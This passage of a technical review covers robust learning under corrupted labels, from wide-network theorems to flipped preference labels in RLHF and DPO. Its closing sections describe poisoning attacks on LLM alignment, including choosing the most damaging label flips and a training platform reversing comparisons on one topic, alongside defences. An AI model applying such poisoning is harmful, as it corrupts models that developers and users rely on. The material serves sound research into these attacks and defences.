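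y · (the average of v(z)ᵀx over normally distributed z, counting z with zᵀx < 0 as zero) ≥ γ

for essentially every clean example (x, y).

If a halfspace separates the raw inputs with margin γ₀, this holds with γ = γ₀/2. It can also hold when no halfspace separates them. Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have label +1, while (0, 1) and (0, −1) have label −1. A halfspace through the origin can give (1, 0) and (−1, 0) the same label only if both lie on its boundary, and it then gives (0, 1) and (0, −1) opposite labels. In the network's features, the best classifier separates the two classes with γ = 0.35.

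### The attacks

The attacker sees the whole clean sample and has unlimited computing power, but doesn't know the learner's random numbers. Wang and colleagues treat three attacks separately, and no theorem covers an attacker who changes both inputs and labels. Each input has d entries. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Attack | Limit on the attacker | Bound on the test error |
|---|---|---|
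| Shifts inputs, with a small total | total length of all shifts at most γ²√n, each at most γ/√d | 1/(γ²√n) |
| Shifts inputs, each by very little | each shift at most 1/√(md) | 1/(γ²n) |
| Flips labels | each label flips with probability β, of order 1/√n | 1/(γ²√n) |

An attacker who shifts inputs chooses which ones to shift and in what direction. Wang and colleagues describe the first attack as allowing arbitrary poisoning of individual examples, but the theorem holds only if each shift is at most about γ/√d. For a 784-pixel image, that is less than 4 per cent of the input's length.

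With label flips, β is the same at every input, so chance alone decides which labels change. This is the constant flip rate from the discussion of halfspaces, where a learner can correct for the noise. But the theorem allows very few flips. Its limit of 1/√n is 0.4 per cent with 60,000 examples, or about 245 labels, and 0.1 per cent with a million. A dishonest worker who labels one car in twenty would exceed both limits.

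The restriction comes from how the proof handles the logistic loss. Averaged over the coin toss, the loss at an example is

log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) + β·y·f(x).

The second part grows as the network becomes more confident of the right answer, because a flipped label then incurs a larger loss. The proof requires β to be small enough that this part is negligible. Other algorithms don't need such a small β. The clean labels come from a halfspace with margin γ in the network's features. Perspectron, run on those features, could therefore handle any constant flip rate below one half, and even the varying rates of Massart noise, with its usual error of η + ε.

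The error bound is for clean data and applies to the average over the n networks that SGD passes through. In the four-input case, with 60,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.1, the bound for label flips is 1.08 with the logarithms included and the unknown constant set to 1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here. For very small shifts in the inputs, the same calculation gives about 0.5 per cent.

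The required width is at least of order 1/γ⁸, again up to logarithms, or about 550,000 units in this example. Four ReLU units with the right weights can compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which has the correct sign at all four inputs.

### Can a network be too wide?

The theorems for shifted inputs also set an upper limit on the width. If the shifts have total length S, the width can be at most about n/(γ⁴S²). This equals the lower limit of 1/γ⁸ when S = γ²√n, so the table gives that value as the largest total. For the attack with very small shifts, the upper limit is implicit, because the allowed shifts get smaller as the network gets wider.

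The upper limit exists because the proof assumes that a shift of length b can change the output by up to √(md)·b. This could happen only if nearly all the units responded to the shift in the same way. With random starting weights, most of their responses cancel, and even the worst shift changes the output by only about √(d/2)·b, whatever the width. A more careful proof might therefore remove the upper limit. Wang and colleagues say they have not shown that SGD fails on wider networks, and they leave the question open.

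It is even less clear whether label flips limit the width. In the published theorem, the largest tolerated β doesn't depend on the width. But according to a remark after the theorem, β must be at most of order 1/m, and the bound on Wang and colleagues' conference poster includes the width.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that very wide networks are more vulnerable to attack. They trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs). Test accuracy rose steadily with width on clean data, but under each of the three attacks it rose, levelled off and then fell. These networks and datasets don't meet the theorems' assumptions, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the formulas for the width.

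To create the shifted inputs, they trained a model on clean data, then moved the inputs in the direction that most harmed the model's performance. Maximising the ordinary loss uses much of the allowed shift to worsen predictions on a few examples that are already badly misclassified, so they used a modified loss that spreads the damage over more examples.

They also tested the convex theory by training linear models on between 500 and 60,000 MNIST images, with a total shift of C√n and C between 50 and 500. Test error fell with more examples and weaker attacks. The curves changed behaviour at about C = 250, close to √60,000 ≈ 245, where the theory stops giving a useful bound.

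### Stopping before the network fits the wrong labels

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that a wide network can tolerate a fixed share of wrong labels if training stops early. The proof assumes that the inputs form K tight clusters of similar size and that all inputs in a cluster have the same true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes differ by at least some gap g.

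The attacker can replace up to a share ρ of the labels in each cluster with labels of other classes. He may choose which ones, so the theorem doesn't need random positions, but he can't concentrate his changes on one cluster. The theorem tolerates

ρ ≤ g/8.

That is a quarter of the labels in each cluster for two classes labelled −1 and +1, but only 2.8 per cent for ten equally spaced classes.

The network trains on squared loss, so at first its prediction for each cluster approaches the mean label there. Corrupting a share ρ of the labels moves this mean by at most 2ρ, or g/4. The learner then rounds the prediction to the nearest class label, which gives the correct label as long as the prediction is off by less than g/2. Rounding therefore removes the error from the shifted mean, which would remain in regression.

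An example with ten cars shows why the wrong labels take longer to fit. The cars have nearly identical descriptions, but nine are correctly labelled +1 and one is wrongly labelled −1. Suppose each car's feature vector has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0.99 with any other car's. If gradient descent starts with predictions of 0 and uses a step size of 0.1, all ten predictions are about 0.8 after one step, because the updates from similar cars reinforce one another. To fit the wrong label, the model has to use the tiny differences between the cars, so each step closes only 0.1 per cent of the remaining gap. The mislabelled car's prediction turns negative only after about 590 steps. If training stops before then, the model gives all ten cars the right label.

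The theorem turns this into a guarantee for gradient descent on the whole training set. With high probability, after at most order K steps (ignoring the dependence on how distinct the clusters are), the network correctly labels every input within the clusters' radius of a cluster centre, including the training examples that were given wrong labels.

The theorem's conditions are strict. For 100 clusters, even ones that are easy to tell apart, it requires a cluster radius of at most g/10,000 and between 10,000 and 100 million hidden units, depending on how the centres are arranged. These figures leave out constants. The required width doesn't grow with the number of examples. The theorem also requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU.

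Li and colleagues also show how far the weights must move to fit wrong labels. Fitting the correct labels requires the weights to move a total distance of order √K, again for clusters that are easy to tell apart. But if two inputs within a distance ε₀ of each other have different labels, fitting both exactly requires the weights to move by at least order g/ε₀. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights might therefore protect against wrong labels much as early stopping does.

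In their experiments, early stopping worked far beyond the theorem's limits. They trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 MNIST images, after replacing up to half of the labels with random ones. After 200 passes through the data, the network fitted nearly all the corrupted labels and predicted poorly. With early stopping, it assigned the true label to close to 100 per cent of the training images, even when half of the labels were corrupted. Random corruption is much easier to handle than the theorem's worst case, because the replacements are spread over ten digits and the true digit remains by far the most common label. The true labels would be harder to recover if an attacker changed every 3 he controlled to an 8.

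After early stopping on CIFAR-10, the losses of clean and corrupted examples were mostly separate with 30 per cent random corruption, but overlapped more at 50 per cent.

### Predictions without parameter recovery

Both theorems guarantee accurate predictions, but neither bounds the distance to w*. In a wide network, many settings of the weights give nearly the same predictions, and training ends close to its random starting point. Two runs on the same data can therefore finish with very different weights and still agree on almost every input. Neuro-Tron can recover its parameters partly because all the units in its networks share one short weight vector. The kernel-regime theorems allow a much richer class of functions, but they require far wider networks than those in Neuro-Tron's experiments.

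Researchers also use the kernel regime to certify individual predictions. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) determines whether an attacker who controls a fraction of the training labels could change a particular prediction. It relies on the fact that training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to training a support vector machine with the neural tangent kernel. The certificates are exact at infinite width, but may be incomplete for a finite network. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the same equivalence for corrupted input features. Certification requires solving an optimisation problem that grows with the number of labelled training examples.

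### When training changes the features

Networks in practical use usually learn new features during training, which the kernel regime rules out. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a network that learns features can still fit clean examples before mislabeled ones. The proof covers a two-layer convolutional network with small starting weights. Each input combines a fixed pattern, whose sign gives the true label, with a block of random noise. The labels of each class flip with a constant probability below one half.

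In the first stage of training, the network learns the pattern and assigns every training example its true label, even when the observed label is wrong. Later it fits some of the wrong labels by memorising the noise in those inputs. Examples with a small loss at the end of the first stage are therefore likely to have correct labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) notes that many practical methods use a small loss to choose which examples to trust.

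Unlike the theorem of Wang and colleagues, this result allows flip rates that don't shrink with the sample size. But it assumes very simple data and noise with at least about n² entries, which is a million for 1,000 examples. The paper also proves that, once training has fitted the wrong labels, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two flip rates. However, its test inputs reuse noise blocks from the training set, with fresh noise added, so the bound doesn't show that memorisation harms predictions on entirely new inputs.

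Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order. They trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and they replaced a chosen share of the answers with random wrong ones. With every optimiser they tried, accuracy early in training rose faster on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, though the difference was not large. They suggest that, when each step uses the whole training set, a wrong label can have a larger effect on the gradient than a correct one.

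This doesn't contradict the theorem of Li and colleagues, because modular addition has no clusters of similar inputs with the same answer. Changing one of the numbers by 1 always changes the answer. But Liu and Lu also saw wrong labels fitted first on MNIST, using a three-layer network, so the lack of clusters can't be the whole explanation. On MNIST, the effect may happen only in the first few steps, before the stage where early stopping helps. A learner can't safely assume that the examples a network fits first have correct labels.

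Liu and Lu also found that the networks could learn the rule and still give wrong answers. In a network trained on clean data, each unit's weights form a wave across the numbers from 0 to 112. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit of a network trained on data with 80 per cent wrong answers, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The network had used the other frequencies mostly to memorise the wrong answers.

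The learner can recover from such heavy corruption because the wrong answers are random. The correct answer still has a probability of 20 per cent, while each of the 112 wrong answers has about 0.7 per cent.

Their results on width also differ from those of Wang and colleagues. With up to 4,097 hidden units, test accuracy did not fall with width once the networks were large enough to fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and with ReLU units it generally kept rising. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, increased the width needed to reach this point. Wang and colleagues saw accuracy fall at large widths even under random label flips, but they used different networks, different data and widths up to 100,000. No theorem yet explains when extra width helps or harms accuracy under corrupted labels.

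## Flipped preference labels in language-model training

Developers train language models partly on preference labels, some of which are wrong. To make a label, a person or another model reads a prompt and two answers and picks the answer that seems better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the labels to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labels, without a reward model.

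### What a flipped pick does

Both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, a) is the true reward of answer a to prompt x, an honest annotator picks a over b with probability

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A reward difference of 0 gives an even chance, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Write m for the margin, which is the reward of the picked answer minus the reward of the rejected one. Training minimises the average of −log σ(m). DPO uses

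τ · log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x))

as the reward, where π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer a, π₀(a|x) is the same probability before preference training, and τ is a constant. Each pick therefore makes the picked answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Reversed picks fit the model of random corruption. The input is the prompt with its two answers, the output is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the annotator picked, and β(x) is the chance of a reversal. A dishonest annotator corresponds to the dishonest worker in the car-pricing example. But even honest picks are random. When the two answers' rewards differ by 2, an honest annotator picks the worse one 12 per cent of the time, so a surprising pick doesn't prove tampering.

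Suppose the attacker reverses one pick in five, whatever the input. When the true difference is 2, the better answer wins 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 73 per cent, of the comparisons. A learner that ignores the flips still ranks the two answers correctly, but it estimates the difference as 0.99, about half the true value.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that the learner knows the flip rate p, which is below one half and the same for every comparison. Their method, rDPO, replaces the loss on each pick with

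((1 − p) · loss on the given pick − p · loss on the reversed pick) / (1 − 2p).

The corrected loss equals the clean loss on average. Let L be the loss on the honest pick and L′ the loss on its reverse. With probability 1 − p the label is the honest pick, and the corrected loss is ((1 − p)L − pL′)/(1 − 2p). With probability p the label is reversed, and L and L′ swap places. In the numerator of the average, the L′ terms have factors −p(1 − p) and +p(1 − p), so they cancel. L has the factor (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, so dividing by 1 − 2p leaves L.

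At a flip rate of p = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 on the given pick and −0.33 on its reverse. If the model's margin on the honest pick is 2, then the loss is L = 0.127 on that pick and L′ = 2.127 on its reverse. The corrected loss is −0.54 when the recorded pick is honest and 2.79 when it is flipped. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, these average to 0.127, which equals L.

The negative value points to a weakness in the corrected loss, which keeps falling as the model grows more confident in a pick, whether the pick is honest or flipped. L′ − L always equals the margin m, so the corrected loss is the ordinary loss minus m·p/(1 − 2p), which is m/3 at p = 0.2. When many comparisons share the same few weights, honest and flipped picks limit each other's effect on those weights. A network that can fit every pick separately needs some other restraint, such as limiting its weights or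 stopping training early.

The main theorem avoids this problem by bounding the weights. For log-linear policies, the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(wᵀφ(x, a)), where φ is a fixed list of d features. If the features of the paired answers differ in every direction, the distance between the learned weights and w* is at most of order

(1 / (γτ(1 − 2p))) · √(d/n)

after n comparisons. The error therefore has no floor. Flips multiply the required number of comparisons by 1/(1 − 2p)², which is 2.8 at p = 0.2 and 25 at p = 0.4. The number γ is the smallest slope of σ over the margins that the permitted weights allow. If margins can reach 5, 1/γ is about 150, and the required number of comparisons grows with its square. A second theorem bounds the average reward that the trained model loses, provided that the starting model's answers are varied enough. For neural networks, the bound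 on the weights contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data.

An earlier heuristic, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds p times the loss on the reversed pick instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident but doesn't undo the flips. In the example with a true difference of 2 and p = 0.2, cDPO gives a difference of 0.56, which is further from the true value than plain DPO's 0.99.

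To test the correction, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to complete film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and they flipped the labels on 40 per cent of 10,000 training pairs at random. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised the mean reward from RLHF from 0.78 to 0.94. These experiments don't test the theorem directly, because the clean labels always favoured the better review, whereas labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model would sometimes favour the worse one.

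They also trained Llama-2-7B on a public set of human comparisons with an unknown flip rate. They tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 on the smaller GPT-2 model and chose 0.1. With GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51 per cent, and DPO improved it by 46 per cent.

### A few corrupted picks at unknown positions

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, don't assume a flip rate. Their model gives each pick i its own additive distortion δ_i, which acts on the reward difference and not on the label:

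probability of pick i = σ(m_i + δ_i).

Only s of the δ_i differ from zero, and none exceeds a constant C in size. The learner fits the rewards and the distortions together, with an ℓ1 penalty, λ times the sum of the |δ_i|, which keeps most of them at exactly zero. For fixed rewards, the best distortion is

δ_i = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m_i, 0),

if λ is the penalty per pick. With λ = 0.1, a pick that the model strongly supports (m = 3) gets no distortion, and one that it strongly contradicts (m = −3) gets 5.2. Substituting this formula back into the objective gives the logistic loss with its slope capped at λ. A contradicted pick can therefore pull on the rewards only with limited force, much as an outlier does under the Huber loss.

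The theorem covers finitely many prompts and answers with bounded rewards. The average squared error in the reward differences, over the pairs in the data, is at most a constant times

(s + number of prompt–answer combinations) / n.

This bound goes to zero as n grows if the number of corrupted picks grows more slowly than n. If the annotators get a fixed share wrong, even 1 per cent, the bound stays above some positive value however large n gets.

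The theorem sets λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the losses over n picks, which amounts to a penalty of 1 per unit of distortion on each pick. One unit of distortion always lowers the logistic loss by less than 1, so the best δ_i is 0 for every pick, and the estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore shows that maximum likelihood tolerates bounded corruption in a vanishing share of picks, but it doesn't show that the penalty helps or that it identifies the corrupted picks.

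The evidence for the penalty is experimental. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on comparisons and measured their performance as a fraction of that achieved by training on the true reward. In one test they reversed the comparisons with the largest true differences. With an eighth of the picks reversed, the running robot HalfCheetah reached 0.84 without the penalty and 0.87 with it. With a quarter reversed, these figures fell to 0.09 and 0.21. On human comparisons with no added flips, the penalty raised the win rate of Llama-2-7B over its starting model from 60 to 64 per cent for dialogue and from 58 to 62 per cent for summaries. Training with the penalty assigned non-zero distortions to 1.2 per cent of the dialogue picks and 10.8 per cent of the summary picks. Claude 3, the judge in these tests, agreed with the annotators less often on those picks than on the others.

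### When the flip rate depends on the answers

Real annotators don't make mistakes at a constant rate. If the learner corrects for a rate p but the true rate at some comparison is β(x), the same calculation as before gives an average loss of

((1 − p − β(x)) · L + (β(x) − p) · L′) / (1 − 2p).

L′ cancels only where the flip rate β(x) equals p. Where the rate is higher, some of the flips' effect remains. Where it is lower, L′ has a negative weight, and the correction makes the model overconfident.

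These errors can combine into a preference that no honest annotator has. Suppose the true reward is 2 per unit of accuracy and length doesn't matter. The more accurate answer is one unit longer in half of the comparisons and one unit shorter in the other half. Tired annotators lean towards long answers, so they flip 40 per cent of the picks when the more accurate answer is shorter and none when it is longer. The average flip rate is 20 per cent, and the learner uses p = 0.2.

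| The more accurate answer is | True difference | Flip rate | Difference found by DPO | Difference found by rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| longer | 2 | 0% | 2 | grows without limit |
| shorter | 2 | 40% | 0.31 | 0.52 |

The two differences in DPO's column give a reward of 1.15 for accuracy and 0.85 for length, so an answer that is one unit more accurate but two units shorter gets a lower total reward. rDPO's correction doesn't fix this. If the learner caps differences at 5, rDPO gives 2.76 for accuracy and 2.24 for length, which weights length slightly more relative to accuracy than DPO does. The flip rate stays below one half throughout, as in Massart noise.

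*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports simulations that show the same pattern. The error measure is the angle between the learned and true weights, averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40 per cent. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the angle was 0.591 for DPO and 0.592 for rDPO. It was 0.566 for the best method tested and 0.153 for a fit to the correct labels. With constant flip rates, DPO and rDPO again had the same angle, but the length of rDPO's weight vector was much closer to the true length.

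### Estimating the flip rate for each comparison

If the learner knew β(x), it could fit the observed picks directly by minimising

−log((1 − β(x)) · σ(m) + β(x) · σ(−m)).

Chowdhury and colleagues reject the constant-rate version of this loss as biased, because its average differs from the clean loss. The bias changes the value of the loss but does not move its minimum. In the first example, with p = 0.2, a difference of 2 predicts exactly the observed 73 per cent.

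Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use this loss in a method called FA-DPO. They estimate β(x) by logistic regression on the answers' lengths and their predictability and rewards under the model, and alternate between updating the flip rates and the language model. They prove that the loss leads to the clean solution if the flip rates are correct, and that the estimated flip rates converge quickly if the language model's preferences are already correct. Neither result covers the actual procedure, which starts with both the flip rates and the correct preferences unknown.

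Annotators' picks alone can't always distinguish a weak preference from a stronger one obscured by flipped labels. If annotators pick the longer of two answers 58 per cent of the time, the true preference for it may be 58 per cent with no flips, or 88 per cent with two in five labels flipped. FA-DPO can distinguish these cases only because it assumes flips follow a simple pattern.

In the experiments, Xu and colleagues simulated annotators with a fixed rule. They computed a score for each comparison with a randomly initialised logistic model and flipped the annotator's pick whenever the score was above a threshold. The flip rate was therefore 1 at some inputs and 0 at the rest, which is outside the Massart model. FA-DPO used only the length features in these experiments. The table gives the share of clean test comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset that each trained model ranked correctly.

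| Model | Picks flipped | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| Pythia-1B | 40% | 52% | 48% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 74% | 74% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65% | 64% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62% | 63% | 78% |

With 40 per cent of the preference labels flipped, Mistral-7B trained with DPO won only 35 per cent of comparisons against the model it started from, as judged by GPT-4o, so the training had made its answers worse. When trained with FA-DPO instead, it won 59 per cent. Better ranking accuracy didn't always mean better answers, though. Pythia-1B trained with DPO won 56 per cent at a flip rate of 20 per cent and 64 per cent at 40 per cent, even though it ranked answers less accurately at the higher rate.

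### Judging picks one at a time

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each pick a reliability between 0 (reversed) and 1 (trusted) and penalises values below 1. It doesn't model what causes the flips. Picks that the current model supports keep a reliability of 1. Picks that it strongly contradicts lose weight, and the method can reverse them.

They prove a limit on any such method. Suppose the learner knows the true rewards and each pick has a 50 per cent chance of having been flipped. If the two answers' rewards differ by d, even the best test is wrong about whether the pick was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 12 per cent at d = 2. No method can identify every flip if a fixed share of the differences stays below some bound as the data grow. A method can identify them all if every difference is slightly larger than log n, where n is the number of comparisons. For 20,000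 comparisons, log n is about 10, and at that difference an honest annotator would pick the worse answer only about once in 20,000 times.

A second theorem covers linear rewards and allows a fixed share of labels to be flipped, even if the flips depend on the inputs. The estimated direction of the weights converges to the true one, and the method finds nearly all flips. But typical reward differences must grow faster than log n, and the first fit must already point in nearly the right direction. Plain DPO provides such a fit if the flips are independent of the features and the inputs are symmetric. In the example with long answers, the plain DPO fit is 36 degrees away from the true direction.

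The theorem also doesn't cover Luo and colleagues' language-model settings, so those results are purely empirical. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with preference labels flipped at random at a constant rate, and gave rDPO and cDPO the true rate. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored each trained model's answers above those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels.

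| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Even with the correct rate, rDPO recovered only part of the lost performance, unlike in the film-review experiment. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, did as well as RW-DPO, but it chose which picks to correct no better than chance. RW-DPO chose better, but at least half of the picks it marked as suspect were correct. Both methods also beat DPO without added flips. Much of their advantage probably comes from making training less sensitive to individual picks rather than from finding the wrong ones.

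### Flips that an attacker chooses

The flips in these language-model experiments were random or followed a fixed rule. An attacker who knows the data can instead choose the most damaging flips, and log-linear DPO makes this easier because each flip shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed amount. Let v be the difference between the features of the picked and the rejected answer. The original label contributes −τσ(−m)v to the gradient, and the flipped label contributes τσ(m)v. Because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the flip shifts the gradient by exactly τv, whatever the current weights are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) builds its attacks on this fact. The attacker can calculate the shift from every flip before training starts and look for a set that adds up to the desired total.

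*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the smallest number of flips that steers a reward model to a chosen target. Its method, based on convex programming, can also reduce the number of flips in an existing poisoned dataset without changing the resulting reward function. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack in which the platform that runs the training identifies the comparisons on one topic and reverses some or all of them, so the reward model learns wrong preferences about it. β(x) can then be 1 on the topic and 0 elsewhere, and the average flip rate may be tiny. Other attackers add comparisons of their own. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses such attacks on RLHF and DPO for linear models, and says it is unclear whether they remain feasible for more general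 ones.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) gives a defence, with proofs, against an attacker who can corrupt a fixed share of the comparisons, including the features of the answers. The learner finds the reward models that are consistent with the data, then chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them.

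Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that the attacker flips at most K of N preference labels and that the learner knows K. Their simplest defence removes the K comparisons with the largest τ‖v‖, because flipping those would shift the gradient most. A flip doesn't change ‖v‖, so flipping labels doesn't affect which comparisons are removed. They prove a limit on how far the trained weights can be from the weights DPO would learn from clean data, whichever labels the attacker flips.

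However, the proof doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without a defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest values of τ‖v‖, divided by N. The explicit bound for trimming contains this sum plus two more terms, because removing comparisons also discards honest information and some flips may survive. A tighter version of the bound can be smaller, but the learner can't compute it without clean labels. Yang and colleagues say their theorem doesn't rank defences. In their experiments on three preference datasets, trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on the high-impact comparisons that it removes.
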